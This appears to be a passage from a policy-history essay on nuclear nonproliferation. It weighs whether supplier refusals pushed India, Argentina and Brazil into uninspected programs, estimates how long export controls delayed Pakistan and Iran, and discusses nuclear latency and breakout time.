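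Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments tend to impose sanctions on programs that already alarm them, and some of those programs would have grown anyway. Governments are also more likely to sign nuclear agreements with a country that is already losing interest in a bomb. Miller's selection argument applies here too. The results give good reason to doubt that sanctions alone will reverse a determined program, but they do not show that threatening a dependent ally is a mistake.

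### When allies doubt the guarantee

If guarantees keep states from building bombs, doubt about those guarantees should make bombs more attractive. South Korean opinion is consistent with this. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organization in Seoul, about 76 percent of respondents supported a South Korean nuclear weapon, the highest share the institute had recorded. North Korea's growing arsenal is an obvious reason, as is doubt about whether an American president would risk an American city to defend Seoul. Support in such polls usually falls when the question mentions sanctions or the loss of American troops, roughly as Miller would predict.

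The government has been more cautious than the public. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might have to build its own weapons if the threat worsened. In April the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Park had also tried to use a nuclear program to get better terms from Washington. Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, has rejected a South Korean bomb but has sought American consent to enrich uranium for reactor fuel.

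European governments have mostly looked for a second protector. In March 2025, after the Trump administration cast doubt on its commitment to NATO, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss how French nuclear weapons might help protect other European countries. Two days later, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal and work more closely with several allies on deterrence. He has insisted that only France's president can decide to use the weapons, so countries that doubt the American promise to defend them would have to trust a similar French promise, backed by a much smaller arsenal.

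## Whether denial pushed India, Argentina and Brazil to build their own

American pressure worked best on governments that relied on the United States for their defense. India, Argentina and Brazil relied on it much less, and all three stayed out of the NPT. After suppliers tightened their terms in the 1970s, each built sensitive plants that inspectors could not enter. Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, said in 1983 that refusals to supply would always fail against a country prepared to use its own engineers. Some critics of export controls go further, arguing that refusals made matters worse because these states built plants outside safeguards that they would otherwise have bought under safeguards or not had at all.

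A plant built after a refusal was not necessarily built because of it. The government may have planned the plant years before, so that the refusal changed only how fast it was built or how much it cost. And if the government meant to keep inspectors out anyway, the refusal did not reduce their access.

### The American law of 1978

Much of the dispute concerns the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. Squassoni (2008) writes in *Looking Back* that the act sought to tighten the criteria for nuclear cooperation, and that thirty years later its objectives were "in no danger of being achieved soon". After a grace period of about two years, American companies could not send reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state without full-scope safeguards, unless the president waived the rule and Congress let the waiver stand. The rule applied to existing agreements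 too, so a customer that had kept its side of a contract could still lose its supply.

Canada had announced a similar policy in December 1976, but West Germany and France still asked for safeguards only on what they sold. Sarkar (2018), in *Whack-A-Mole*, finds that the Ford and Carter administrations only partly succeeded in restraining the two countries. "Denial" in these cases therefore mostly meant that the United States and Canada refused to sell, and a buyer could often try other suppliers.

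### India finishes what Canada began

Canada was helping India build two power reactors in Rajasthan when India tested its nuclear device in 1974. Canada suspended its help within days and ended it in 1976. Indian engineers finished the second reactor themselves, then used much the same 200-megawatt or so Canadian design for a series of reactors. Canada moved on to much larger reactors, but India did not start up a larger one of its own until 2005.

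| Reactor | Main builder | Construction began | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1 | An American company | 1964 | 1969 |
| Rajasthan 1 | Canada and India | 1965 | 1973 |
| Rajasthan 2 | Canada and India, then India alone | 1968 | 1981 |
| Madras 1 | India | 1971 | 1984 |
| Narora 1 | India | 1976 | 1991 |

Denial did not cause all of this delay, since Madras was India's first attempt to build a power reactor on its own and nuclear projects ran late in many countries. But India was short of heavy water, which reactors of this type need and which Canada no longer supplied. Its own heavy-water plants started late, and an explosion damaged one of them in 1977. The Soviet Union agreed to supply some for Rajasthan, but only under safeguards that would follow the water into any reactor that used it, so in this case Canada's denial led to more inspection. Gary Milhollin, an American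 critic of India's program, later calculated that India could not have made enough heavy water for the uninspected reactors it started in the mid-1980s, and concluded that it had secretly bought some abroad. India denied this. In the 1980s the government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it had only about 2,700 by then.

Denial clearly slowed India's program, but there is much less evidence that it drove the program out of inspectors' reach. India began building Madras 1 without a foreign partner, and so without safeguards, three years before Canada withdrew. Its reprocessing plant and the reactor that supplied plutonium for the test were already outside IAEA safeguards too. At most, denial could have kept later power reactors, such as Narora, from being inspected, and only if India would otherwise have bought them from Canada. That is doubtful, because India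 was short of foreign currency and had wanted to build its own reactors since the 1950s.

The dispute over American fuel for Tarapur, the American-built power station near Bombay, is an even weaker example. A statement to the Parliament of India (1981) said that under the 1963 agreement the United States would supply enriched uranium for the station, and India would use only that uranium there until 1993 and accept safeguards on it. Deliveries began to slip after Washington changed its procedures in 1975. According to ThePrint, Carter approved further shipments in 1980, and a Senate attempt to block them failed by 46 votes to 48. The United States later stopped supplying the fuel, but President Ronald Reagan agreed that France could take over, and the two governments announced the arrangement in November 1982. The dispute left India with a lasting grievance, but India responded by finding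 another seller, and Tarapur stayed under safeguards.

Some Americans thought the mistake was pressing India too little. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, from the mid-1980s, argued that Washington hardly used the controls attached to its exports, and that the suppliers together could still restrict India to peaceful uses. The group's *Tarapur* brief added that the United States could threaten to stop the fuel only until the agreement ended in 1993. But by then India had reactors and a reprocessing plant that did not depend on American fuel, so the threat would mainly have affected plants that inspectors could already visit.

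The Indian case therefore gives the claim little support. Papers from India's Department of Atomic Energy could change this if they showed that the department still planned in the early 1970s to buy more reactors abroad under safeguards, but it has released few of its records from those years.

### Argentina's secret plant

Argentina had also long wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers. According to an American intelligence assessment in the Wilson Center's digital archive, the first sign that it had decided to develop a complete fuel cycle came in the mid-1960s, when it built a reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, soon after a military coup, Castro Madero became head of the atomic energy commission and made completing the fuel cycle its main goal.

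Enrichment was a small part of these plans. Argentina had chosen power reactors that run on natural uranium, so it needed enriched uranium only for research reactors. In 1976 Castro Madero said Argentina had not yet settled on an enrichment policy and suggested studying a plant that several Latin American countries would share, according to Hurtado de Mendoza's *Periferia y fronteras tecnológicas*, a history based partly on the commission's internal papers.

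In November 1977, Argentina agreed to build a research reactor for Peru. The design used uranium enriched to 90 percent, which the United States would not supply. Argentine engineers redesigned it to use uranium enriched to 20 percent, but the United States refused to supply that too. In June 1978, three months after the American law took effect, a group of scientists proposed an enrichment plant, and on August 1 Castro Madero secretly authorized the work. Conrado Varotto, the physicist who led it, later said the American law had prompted the decision.

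According to Hurtado de Mendoza, the group began by reading published papers in a library. They chose gaseous diffusion, the method used at the wartime Oak Ridge plant, because they thought Argentine industry could make the equipment but could not design centrifuges. This is some evidence against Kemp's view that nearly any country could have built simple centrifuges by about this time. The group enriched a few milligrams in February 1981 and had a pilot plant working at Pilcaniyeu, a remote site in Patagonia, by July 1983. Castro Madero announced it on November 18, three weeks before an elected government took office.

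The project had cost $62.5 million over five years, with 15.5 percent spent on foreign goods. In a 1982 internal note, Varotto wrote that the technology was entirely Argentine and that none of the imports were on an embargo list. One group of machines came entirely from the United States, and some of them arrived during the Falklands War. CIA's *Argentina* (1985) reports that the company building the plant also bought equipment in Western Europe through dummy companies. The suppliers' guidelines did not yet cover dual-use goods, so Argentina could still buy American equipment to replace the fuel that the United States had cut off.

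This is the best evidence that denial led a country to build a plant. Argentina had the ambition before 1978 but apparently no enrichment project, and the refusal gave its engineers both a reason and a political argument for starting one. CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) was more cautious, recording Castro Madero's explanation but noting that Argentina had for years wanted a complete fuel cycle outside safeguards. The project also continued even though, by 1982, before Pilcaniyeu worked, the Soviet Union had agreed to enrich uranium for Argentina and China had sold it some.

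Another possible motive was a nuclear submarine. The secret proposal of 1978 mentioned "national security", which Hymans took as a reference to submarine fuel. Eduardo Santos, the physicist who drafted it, told Hurtado de Mendoza that the phrase meant economic independence. The first known design studies for a submarine reactor came after the Falklands War in 1982, which supports Santos's account. Commission and navy papers from 1976 to early 1978 would help settle the matter. If they included a budget for enrichment, the American law would look more like an excuse than a cause.

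Argentina's other plants show how far buying abroad brought inspection with it. The CIA's 1985 report gives their status.

| Plant | Built or supplied by | Under safeguards, or due to be |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | West Germany and Canada | Yes |
| First large uranium dioxide plant | West Germany | Yes |
| Other uranium dioxide plants | Argentina | No |
| Large heavy-water plant | Switzerland | Yes |
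| Pilot heavy-water plant | Argentina | No |
| Reprocessing plant | Argentina | No |
| Enrichment plant | Argentina | No |

The imported plants came with inspectors and the home-built ones did not, but this is weaker support for the critics than it first appears, because Argentina was building its own heavy-water and uranium dioxide plants alongside the ones it bought. Selling to Argentina brought the imported plants under inspection without stopping the country from building uninspected ones. An agreement also did not guarantee good inspection. According to the CIA, the IAEA noted in 1981 that Argentina's first power reactor had never been under effective safeguards, partly because of faulty camera coverage.

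The results were modest for the money Argentina spent on its whole nuclear program. The military government quadrupled the nuclear budget to over $1 billion a year, which Hurtado de Mendoza thinks an elected government could hardly have done. The reprocessing plant had cost about $400 million when the commission canceled it, unfinished, in 1991. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* describes the original capacity of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant as modest, and it was far too small to supply even one typical large power reactor. Argentina shut the plant by 1996, reopened it in 2015, and had suspended operations again by 2018, according to International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina halts operations of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment facility* (2018). The plant was a poor investment as a way to reduce dependence on foreign fuel, though a plant too small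 for power reactors can still be large enough for a bomb program. The CIA found no evidence that Argentina intended to build a weapon and thought it mainly wanted prestige.

### Brazil's parallel program

Brazil's plans for a full fuel cycle were even older. Patti's *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)* traces them through Brazilian National Security Council records, starting with a proposal that Admiral Álvaro Alberto sent in 1947. In the 1950s Brazil bought centrifuges from West Germany over American objections. In 1967 the military government adopted a plan to master the fuel cycle, and several ministers wanted to keep the option of using nuclear energy for security purposes.

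As late as August 1974, Brazil's government chose to obtain the technology for every stage of fuel production by working with a foreign partner. It was in a hurry because oil prices had risen and the United States had just revised its contracts for reactor fuel. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply at least eight reactors and a complete fuel cycle, all under IAEA safeguards.

West Germany offered Brazil the "jet nozzle", an enrichment method it had not yet proved on an industrial scale. It withheld the more reliable centrifuge, saying that the technology belonged to the European company Urenco. The United States was pressing West Germany at the time to withhold sensitive technology. But *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra 2021), an archival study of the deal, identifies making the jet nozzle viable as one of West Germany's own interests, so denial was not the only reason for the choice.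 Dalaqua, who has written a history of Brazil's centrifuges, cites an official estimate of $280 million for the jet-nozzle plant. The Carnegie Endowment writes that after 15 years Brazil had little to show for the German deal except an unfinished reactor and an unsuccessful enrichment program.

The agreement also left out the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. France and Britain would provide it only if Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards. A council document of June 18, 1979 reports the government's decision to develop the process at home, outside the German agreement and without international safeguards. The document is stronger evidence than Varotto's later recollection because it is a government record from the time of the decision and links the secret project to the suppliers' terms.

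The critics' claim leaves out that Brazil could have had the technology under safeguards if it had opened all its nuclear activities to inspectors. Brazil was willing to accept safeguards on imported plants, as the German agreement had provided, but not on everything. A looser offer would probably have kept this step under inspection, but it would also have left Brazil free to build other plants in secret, as Argentina was doing.

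The "parallel program", as Brazilians came to call it, soon went far beyond the missing step. By the early 1980s Brazil could make the gas, and the navy had developed centrifuges. A top-secret 1985 document listed submarine propulsion and "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes" among the program's aims. Suppliers' refusals cannot explain the interest in explosives. No supplier would have sold them under safeguards, and Brazil had insisted since 1967 on its right to develop them. In September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium.

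It is also unclear how much of the program was truly Brazilian. Dalaqua notes that the centrifuges from the 1950s may have helped researchers, and that Brazil imported uranium hexafluoride from China and centrifuge parts from elsewhere. She argues that supporters of the centrifuge program used the idea of nuclear autonomy to promote their policies. They had reason to stress foreign refusals, because doing so made a secret military project easier to defend. In *The Military Nuclear Program in Brazil*, Barletta (1997) puts more weight on domestic politics, arguing that the program survived because its backers built a coalition that could protect its money and staff.

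Denial explains why Brazil began working outside safeguards in 1979 better than it explains how far the work went. Brazilian military papers from 1975 to 1978 could weaken even the case that denial prompted the work, if they showed that officers were already planning secret plants while the German deal still looked promising. French evidence may take longer to emerge, because the National Security Archive reports that a 2008 law in effect closed France's nuclear records to researchers indefinitely.

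### The rivals inspect each other

In December 1983 the CIA reported that Argentina's announcement had given officials in Brazil and Chile who distrusted Argentina stronger arguments for research outside safeguards. The refusal to supply fuel for a small reactor could therefore have contributed to an arms race between Argentina and Brazil.

That did not happen, partly because the two military governments had already begun to talk. In 1980 their presidents signed a declaration confirming that both programs were peaceful. On the day of the enrichment announcement, President Reynaldo Bignone told his Brazilian counterpart about it in a personal letter (Bignone 1983, *Letter, Argentinian President Bignone to Brazilian President Figueiredo*), and Brazil publicly congratulated Argentina. Pereira (2017) finds that officers led this early dialogue despite their mistrust, and that civilians became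 more involved after Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and Sarney, signed a joint nuclear declaration in November 1985, and technical exchanges and high-level visits followed. In September 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, sealed the shafts that the air force had dug for nuclear tests. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, to account for nuclear material and inspect each other's plants, and agreed to IAEA inspections as well.

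The secret plants stayed outside inspection for roughly a decade. Civilian rule does not fully explain why that ended, because Alfonsín at first refused full-scope safeguards, as the generals had. Both countries were in deep economic trouble and had unfinished German reactors, and Germany was moving to require full-scope safeguards. Suppliers' demands for safeguards had helped to drive Brazil's work into secrecy in 1979. They may also have helped to bring it back under inspection twelve years later, when the government had less to hide and more to gain from trade. Brazil kept the skills it had developed. Barletta points out that the Brazilian military's nuclear work continued almost unchanged after 1991, and Brazil still enriches uranium with centrifuges that its navy developed.

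## How many years nuclear controls bought

Argentina and Brazil each spent more than a decade enriching uranium outside inspection, and both changed course before either had a bomb. Many defenders of export controls base their argument on histories like these. They concede that controls rarely stop a determined government, but say they slow it down and that something may change in the meantime. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), an early statement of this view written by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concluded that controls cannot completely block proliferation but "can buy valuable time" for other policies to work. It also warned that the benefits are hard to measure, and that controls may significantly delay one program but do little against another.

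### What counts as delay

The delay caused by controls is the time between when a state would have gained a given capability without them and when it actually did. Historians can sometimes find the actual date, but they have to estimate the other. A program's timeline is not enough to make that estimate, because controls may have added ten years to a program that took fifteen, or may not have delayed it at all.

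Any estimate of the delay also has to specify which capability was delayed. *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs* (Koch 2014) dates Pakistan's decision to start a weapons program to 1972, its first weapons-grade uranium to 1983 and its first nuclear tests to 1998. The program therefore took 11 years to produce weapons-grade uranium and 26 years to test a weapon. The longer figure greatly exaggerates Pakistan's difficulties, because Pakistan could deliver a bomb more than ten years before it tested one.

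A nuclear project can slip by much more than supply controls delayed it. Suppose a government planned to have fissile material in year 8 but got it in year 13. A foreign supplier had refused to sell it some parts, which its engineers needed three years to make. During the first of those years, the project was also waiting for a late building. A staff dispute added two more years. The refusal therefore accounts for only two of the five years of delay.

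| Invented figures, in years | Without the refusal | With the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 8 | 8 |
| Late building | 1 | 1 |
| Staff dispute | 2 | 2 |
| Extra wait for the refused parts | 0 | 2 |
| Fissile material in year | 11 | 13 |

The schedule slipped by five years, and the engineers spent three years replacing the parts, but the refusal caused only two years of delay. If the building had been three years late, the refusal would have caused no delay.

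A refusal to sell can also delay a program no longer than the buyer needs to get around it. If Kemp is right that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, refusing to sell centrifuge designs to a competent government delays it only for as long as its own engineers need to develop one. Refusals can cause much longer delays for a government that cannot make a substitute at all.

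### Estimating the date that never happened

The simplest method is to compare programs from before and after controls tightened. Hymans found that successful projects launched before 1970 took seven years on average, and later ones took 17. It would be a mistake to credit controls with the whole ten-year difference. The later average covers only three countries, and McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) point out in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* that one of them, South Africa, succeeded fairly quickly. If South Africa took seven years, Pakistan and North Korea must have averaged about 22. The averages also leave out the six later projects that failed, because they have no completion time.

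Hymans's choice of 1970 to divide the projects is also awkward, because the suppliers did not agree on guidelines until 1975 or cover dual-use goods until 1992, and the piecemeal controls that Stewart describes took years to arrange. Much of the slowdown therefore happened while the controls still had many gaps.

The countries that tried to build a bomb had also changed. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions kept governments that depended on the United States from starting. If so, the later group lacked many American allies with strong industries and competent administrations, which could probably have built a bomb quickly. Their absence would raise the average time to build one even if supply controls slowed nobody down.

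A more direct method is to trace particular purchases that suppliers blocked and ask what the buyer did instead, how long that took, and whether the rest of the program could continue in the meantime. There are many cases to trace. *Nuclear Supply Dynamics* (Choi 2012) counts about 27 countries that tried to obtain enrichment or reprocessing, and finds that nearly 80 percent of them managed to import at least the core components. Most programs depended on imports, which gave suppliers a chance to slow them, but most also got much of what they wanted. Tracing gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but it requires the program's own schedules, which governments seldom release, and it misses purchases that buyers never attempted because they expected a refusal.

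Researchers can also compare forecasts with what happened. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* quotes a former Israeli military intelligence chief's claim that almost any industrialized country could produce a weapon in four to five years. Compared with the actual average of 17 years, that would suggest a delay of twelve years or more. But the forecast may have been wrong, and it was about industrialized countries, while Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer. A government may also choose to go slowly. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) finds that most states able to make fissile material have delayed building a weapon or have not built one.

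The larger forecasts of the 1960s have the same weakness. Some analysts expected dozens of nuclear states, and Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, attributes their error mainly to a political climate, created by the United States, that encouraged governments to hold back. The gap between forecast and outcome therefore reflects that climate as well as export controls. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks it hopeless to look for a single measure of how close a country is to a bomb, because political choices affect how fast the technology develops and the technology in turn affects those choices.

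Participants know things that outsiders cannot, such as which missing part delayed them, but they also have reputations to protect. Managers can blame foreigners for their own mistakes, or exaggerate the obstacles to make their success more impressive. Even basic dates can depend on their accounts. Koch's widely accepted date for Pakistan's weapons-grade uranium comes from what A. Q. Khan told a Pakistani newspaper in May 1998, two days after the country's first tests. Khan ran the enrichment program and was competing with another agency for credit for the bomb, so he had reason to give an early date.

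### Why programs speed up and slow down

Koch's dissertation separates a nuclear weapons program's stage, or what it has achieved, from its pace, which depends on decisions to speed up or slow down. Those decisions are usually secret and may take years to have any visible effect. She used records of every known nuclear weapons program to estimate how the likelihood of a decision to accelerate varied with the country's institutions. Unlike a simple average of completion times, this kind of model can include programs that never produced a bomb.

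She found that governments with weaker civilian control over the military were less likely to accelerate their programs, while those with more independent nuclear agencies were more likely to. Foreign threats mattered a good deal to whether a government started a program, but much less to its pace afterwards. If she is right, a long program may reflect how a country is governed more than what suppliers refused to sell it. But her model explains decisions, not technical progress, so it cannot show how many years a program lost because it lacked a machine. The decisions may also depend on supply, since a government may order its scientists to hurry because a supplier failed to deliver.

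In "Frustration and Delay", a 2019 article in *Security Studies*, Koch argues that the delays caused by supply controls change the politics inside a program. This adds to the usual argument, which treats the years gained as time for outsiders to act. A leader who approved a five-year project must still pay for it in the tenth year, when there may be a new finance minister, a rival project or a better relationship with the old enemy. In her later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, Koch stresses that military and nuclear agencies shape what leaders hear about costs and benefits. When a project stalls, agencies that dislike it can report the delay to leaders.

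Delays caused by supply controls can also strengthen a program's supporters. Argentina's nuclear engineers used the American refusal to supply reactor fuel to argue for building an enrichment plant, and the government funded it. Whether a delay weakens or strengthens a program's supporters probably depends on whom people at home blame for it.

### Pakistan changes its route

Pakistan first hoped to make plutonium, and France agreed to sell it a reprocessing plant. Under heavy American pressure, France backed out in 1977 and 1978, and the plant never opened as planned. Denial clearly worked here, but Pakistan already had a second route, because Khan had offered it stolen centrifuge designs in 1974 and come home at the end of 1975. Koch dates decisions to accelerate the program to 1975 and 1977, before and during France's withdrawal.

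The delay from the cancellation is therefore the time between when Pakistan would have had plutonium from the French plant and 1983, when it had weapons-grade uranium. If the plant would have opened in 1980 and given Pakistan enough plutonium for a bomb by 1981, the cancellation caused a two-year delay. If Pakistan would not have had the plutonium before 1983, it caused none. This is a serious possibility because the plant and the Canadian-built reactor that would have supplied its used fuel were both to be under safeguards. Pakistan would have had to divert the material despite inspections, or copy the plant and find fuel elsewhere.

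The plutonium route was delayed much longer. Pakistan did not start up its own plutonium-producing reactor until 1998, about twenty years after France withdrew. Denial made Pakistan's later arsenal smaller and less varied than it might have been, but it had little effect on when Pakistan could first build a bomb, so the plutonium delay alone overstates how well denial worked.

Controls on centrifuge parts might have delayed Pakistan longer, since it bought many of them in Europe, but the controls mostly came too late. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* reviews American efforts in Pakistan from 1972 to 1980, along with three other cases, and concludes that optimism about Washington's ability to dissuade countries from making nuclear fuel is misplaced.

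### Iran's two decades

Iran looks like the strongest example of a long delay. It began centrifuge research around 1985, bought drawings and parts from Khan's network from 1987, and announced in April 2006, about 21 years after it began, that it had enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors. Pakistan took about seven years, from 1976 to 1983, to go from setting up its centrifuge project to making weapons-grade uranium, which is harder.

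Some of the 14-year difference has nothing to do with export controls. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988. It also suspended enrichment, with interruptions, between late 2003 and early 2006, under a deal with Britain, France and Germany. Subtracting three years for the war and two for the suspension leaves nine. Nine years is a generous upper limit on the delay controls caused, because it includes delays from all the program's other problems, such as bad management and having access only to Khan's salesmen, when Pakistan had Khan himself.

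Controls did contribute to Iran's delay. By the 1990s most suppliers would not openly sell Iran enrichment equipment, so it bought used and faulty parts from smugglers, and its engineers struggled with them for years. In 1995 Russia dropped a planned sale of a centrifuge plant to Iran under American pressure. The plant might have been running by the early 2000s, probably under inspection, and Iran would have gained trained staff even if it never diverted any uranium.

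China's refusal probably delayed Iran less. In 1997 China agreed to cancel a plant that would have made the gas used in enrichment, but Iran already had the plans and opened its own version around 2004. Iran's centrifuges were not ready to use large amounts of the gas much earlier, so most of the seven years it spent on the plant did not delay its program, much as in the invented example.

Forecasts of when Iran would get a bomb are a poor guide to how long controls delayed it. In January 1995 the *New York Times* reported that American and Israeli officials feared Iran could have one in about five years. By 2012 Israeli intelligence had moved its earliest date to 2015 or 2016. The forecasts could have kept slipping because controls were working, because officials had overrated Iranian engineering, or because Iran was in no hurry. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had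 stopped its work on weapon design in 2003, which supports the last explanation for at least part of the period.

### Using the time

Delay does little good unless it gives time for a country's leaders or their aims to change. When Libya gave up its program in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi had been trying to get nuclear weapons on and off for about three decades. By then he badly wanted to end his country's isolation, and he had no working enrichment plant to bargain with or be proud of. In Argentina and Brazil, civilian governments replaced military ones and relations between the two countries improved. In South Korea, the president who most wanted the bomb died before he had the means to make one.

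Pakistan's leadership also changed, but its interests stayed the same. In July 1977 a general overthrew Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who had started the nuclear program, and the army still saw a nuclear-armed India as its main danger. The United States cut off aid over the enrichment plant in April 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets, and in 1981 the United States and Pakistan agreed on a $3.2 billion aid package. During any years that denial gained, the United States, its main sponsor, was more focused on Afghanistan. Koch finds that Pakistan slowed its program in 1989, perhaps partly to reassure the Americans, but by then its leaders had agreed that they had enough to deter an attack.

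In McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, Michael Chase concludes from slow programs that governments have ample time for diplomacy and need not resort to preventive attack. This is sound advice as long as the program is slow and outsiders can tell. The builders also use the time to train people and gain political allies. Choi observes that governments are hard to persuade once they have invested heavily in a weapons program, so an early delay is probably worth more than the same delay near the end.

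### From nothing to about nine years

Under the assumptions above, controls delayed Pakistan by zero to two years. They delayed Iran by at most nine years, and three to five seems more realistic after subtracting the part of the delay caused by bad management and Iran's own hesitation. Controls have therefore probably delayed governments that depend on imports and already have an active program by one to five years. The delay could be close to zero for a country with good engineers and ordinary machine tools. These estimates exclude governments that never started a program because it looked too hard, for which the delay is indefinite.

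The weakest assumption is that Iran, with free access to suppliers, would have worked as fast as Pakistan did. If Hymans is right that weak institutions slow nuclear programs, Iran would have been slow without controls too, and even three years may overstate the delay the controls caused. But good equipment and foreign technicians might have made up for poor managers, in which case the delay could be closer to nine years.

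Internal schedules from the two programs would narrow the range most, especially if they showed what each team was waiting for in a given year. Researchers could then compare them with the suppliers' denial notices, which remain confidential. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment proposed that Washington publish summaries of the dual-use exports it approved, without trade secrets, so outside investigators could look for suspicious buying patterns. Similar summaries of refusals, released after twenty or thirty years, would show which purchases suppliers blocked and when those buyers found substitutes.

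## States that can build a bomb and stop short

Several states have gained the means to make fissile material and then gone decades without building a weapon. Suppliers failed to keep enrichment or reprocessing technology from them, and sometimes sold it to them. Whether this outcome counts as a success depends on how long a state can remain able to build a weapon without doing so, and on how its rivals react in the meantime.

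Specialists call the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly latent capability, or nuclear latency. The term covers plants and skills, whatever their owner intends. Hedging means deliberately keeping that capability as an option. Ariel Levite, whose *Never Say Never Again* helped establish the idea, described it as a strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, a way to get weapons within a few weeks to a few years, and he thought Japan was the clearest example. Outsiders can photograph an enrichment plant, but they have to guess its purpose, which can change without any change to the plant. For example, a government that built one purely for reactor fuel may come to value the option of building weapons years later, when a neighbor tests a bomb.

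### Measuring the distance to a bomb

In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset that measures latency by whether a state has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann uses a newer version to count about 250 plants in 33 countries since the 1940s. Ten of those countries built nuclear weapons (today's nine nuclear states and South Africa) and 23 did not. The plants range from laboratory to commercial scale, so the count groups together states at very different distances from a bomb.

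A finer measure is breakout time, the estimated time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon once it decided to. For a state with centrifuges, analysts calculate it from the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile and the capacity of the centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated that the 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior US defense official, told Congress that it had fallen to about 12 days. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was probably less than a week.

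These figures leave out the work of turning the material into a weapon, which American officials expected to take Iran at least several more months, though people often misread them as the time to a bomb. They also assume that the state would use plants inspectors know about and that nothing would break down. A secret plant could shorten the true time, and technical trouble could lengthen it. The estimates are still useful for planning inspections. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that, under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, so a state with a breakout time of 12 days could produce enough material for a bomb between two visits.

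Plutonium stocks can also overstate how close a country is to an arsenal. Japan declared about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024. That is 5,550 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms, and Russia has roughly that many warheads. But about 35.8 tonnes of the plutonium was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel. The 8.6 tonnes in Japan came to 1,075 significant quantities, but some of it was already in reactor fuel, and Japan would have to separate it again. All of it was under safeguards, so inspectors would probably notice a large diversion within weeks. Japan also has no known weapon design and has never tested a device.

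Dividing Japan's plutonium stock by the amount needed per bomb gives the number of bombs it could make, but not how soon it could make the first. Japan would be about as close to its first bomb with a hundredth of the plutonium. Fuhrmann calls the common remark that Japan is a screwdriver's turn from a bomb "a bit of an exaggeration".

### Deterring with a bomb that does not exist

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had reactors and a small reprocessing facility at the time. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's book, opens with this threat.

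He thinks such threats can work in three ways. A state can threaten to build a bomb if a rival provokes it, as when a Japanese defense official said that a North Korean missile landing on Japanese soil would start the process. It can threaten to build a bomb and then use it as delayed punishment. Or it can be so close to having a bomb that an enemy cannot be sure it does not already have one.

All of these threats have weaknesses. An attacker may hope to win, or to destroy the plants, before the bomb is ready. The threatened state would face heavy sanctions and lose allies if it built a bomb, so rivals may doubt that it would go ahead. The plants may also provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to help only a state that has a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, has a great deal at stake, and can convince others it is not racing for a bomb. Volpe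 (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, similarly finds a "sweet spot" for states that use the threat of a bomb to bargain with Washington. They need enough latency to make the threat credible, but not so much that a promise to stop is hard to believe.

To test the theory, Fuhrmann took pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and measured how similarly they voted at the United Nations. He compared the change in agreement after one rival gained a sensitive plant with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. If agreement rose by three points in the first kind of pair and one point in the second, he would attribute two points to the plant. He also coded whether each latent state was racing for a weapon or holding back.

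The rivals' agreement improved by 8 to 12 percent for at least six years when the latent state held back, and worsened by 10 to 32 percent when it raced. In other tests, latent states that held back had fewer international crises, and those allied with the United States eventually got more American troops. States that raced faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes are a weak test of deterrence because a government risks little by how it votes. Two rivals may vote alike more often and still be ready to fight. The results on crises are a more direct test, but they also depend on Fuhrmann's coding of which states were restrained. Historians can read a government's secret papers before judging whether it was restrained, while its rivals had to guess at the time.

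Mehta and Whitlark's finding in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* is more pessimistic: "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". They used measures of latency and a range of military and bargaining outcomes to test whether enrichment and reprocessing plants act as a "virtual deterrent" or mainly attract sanctions and preventive strikes. Writing after the 2015 nuclear deal, they expected latency to do Iran's economy and security more harm than good.

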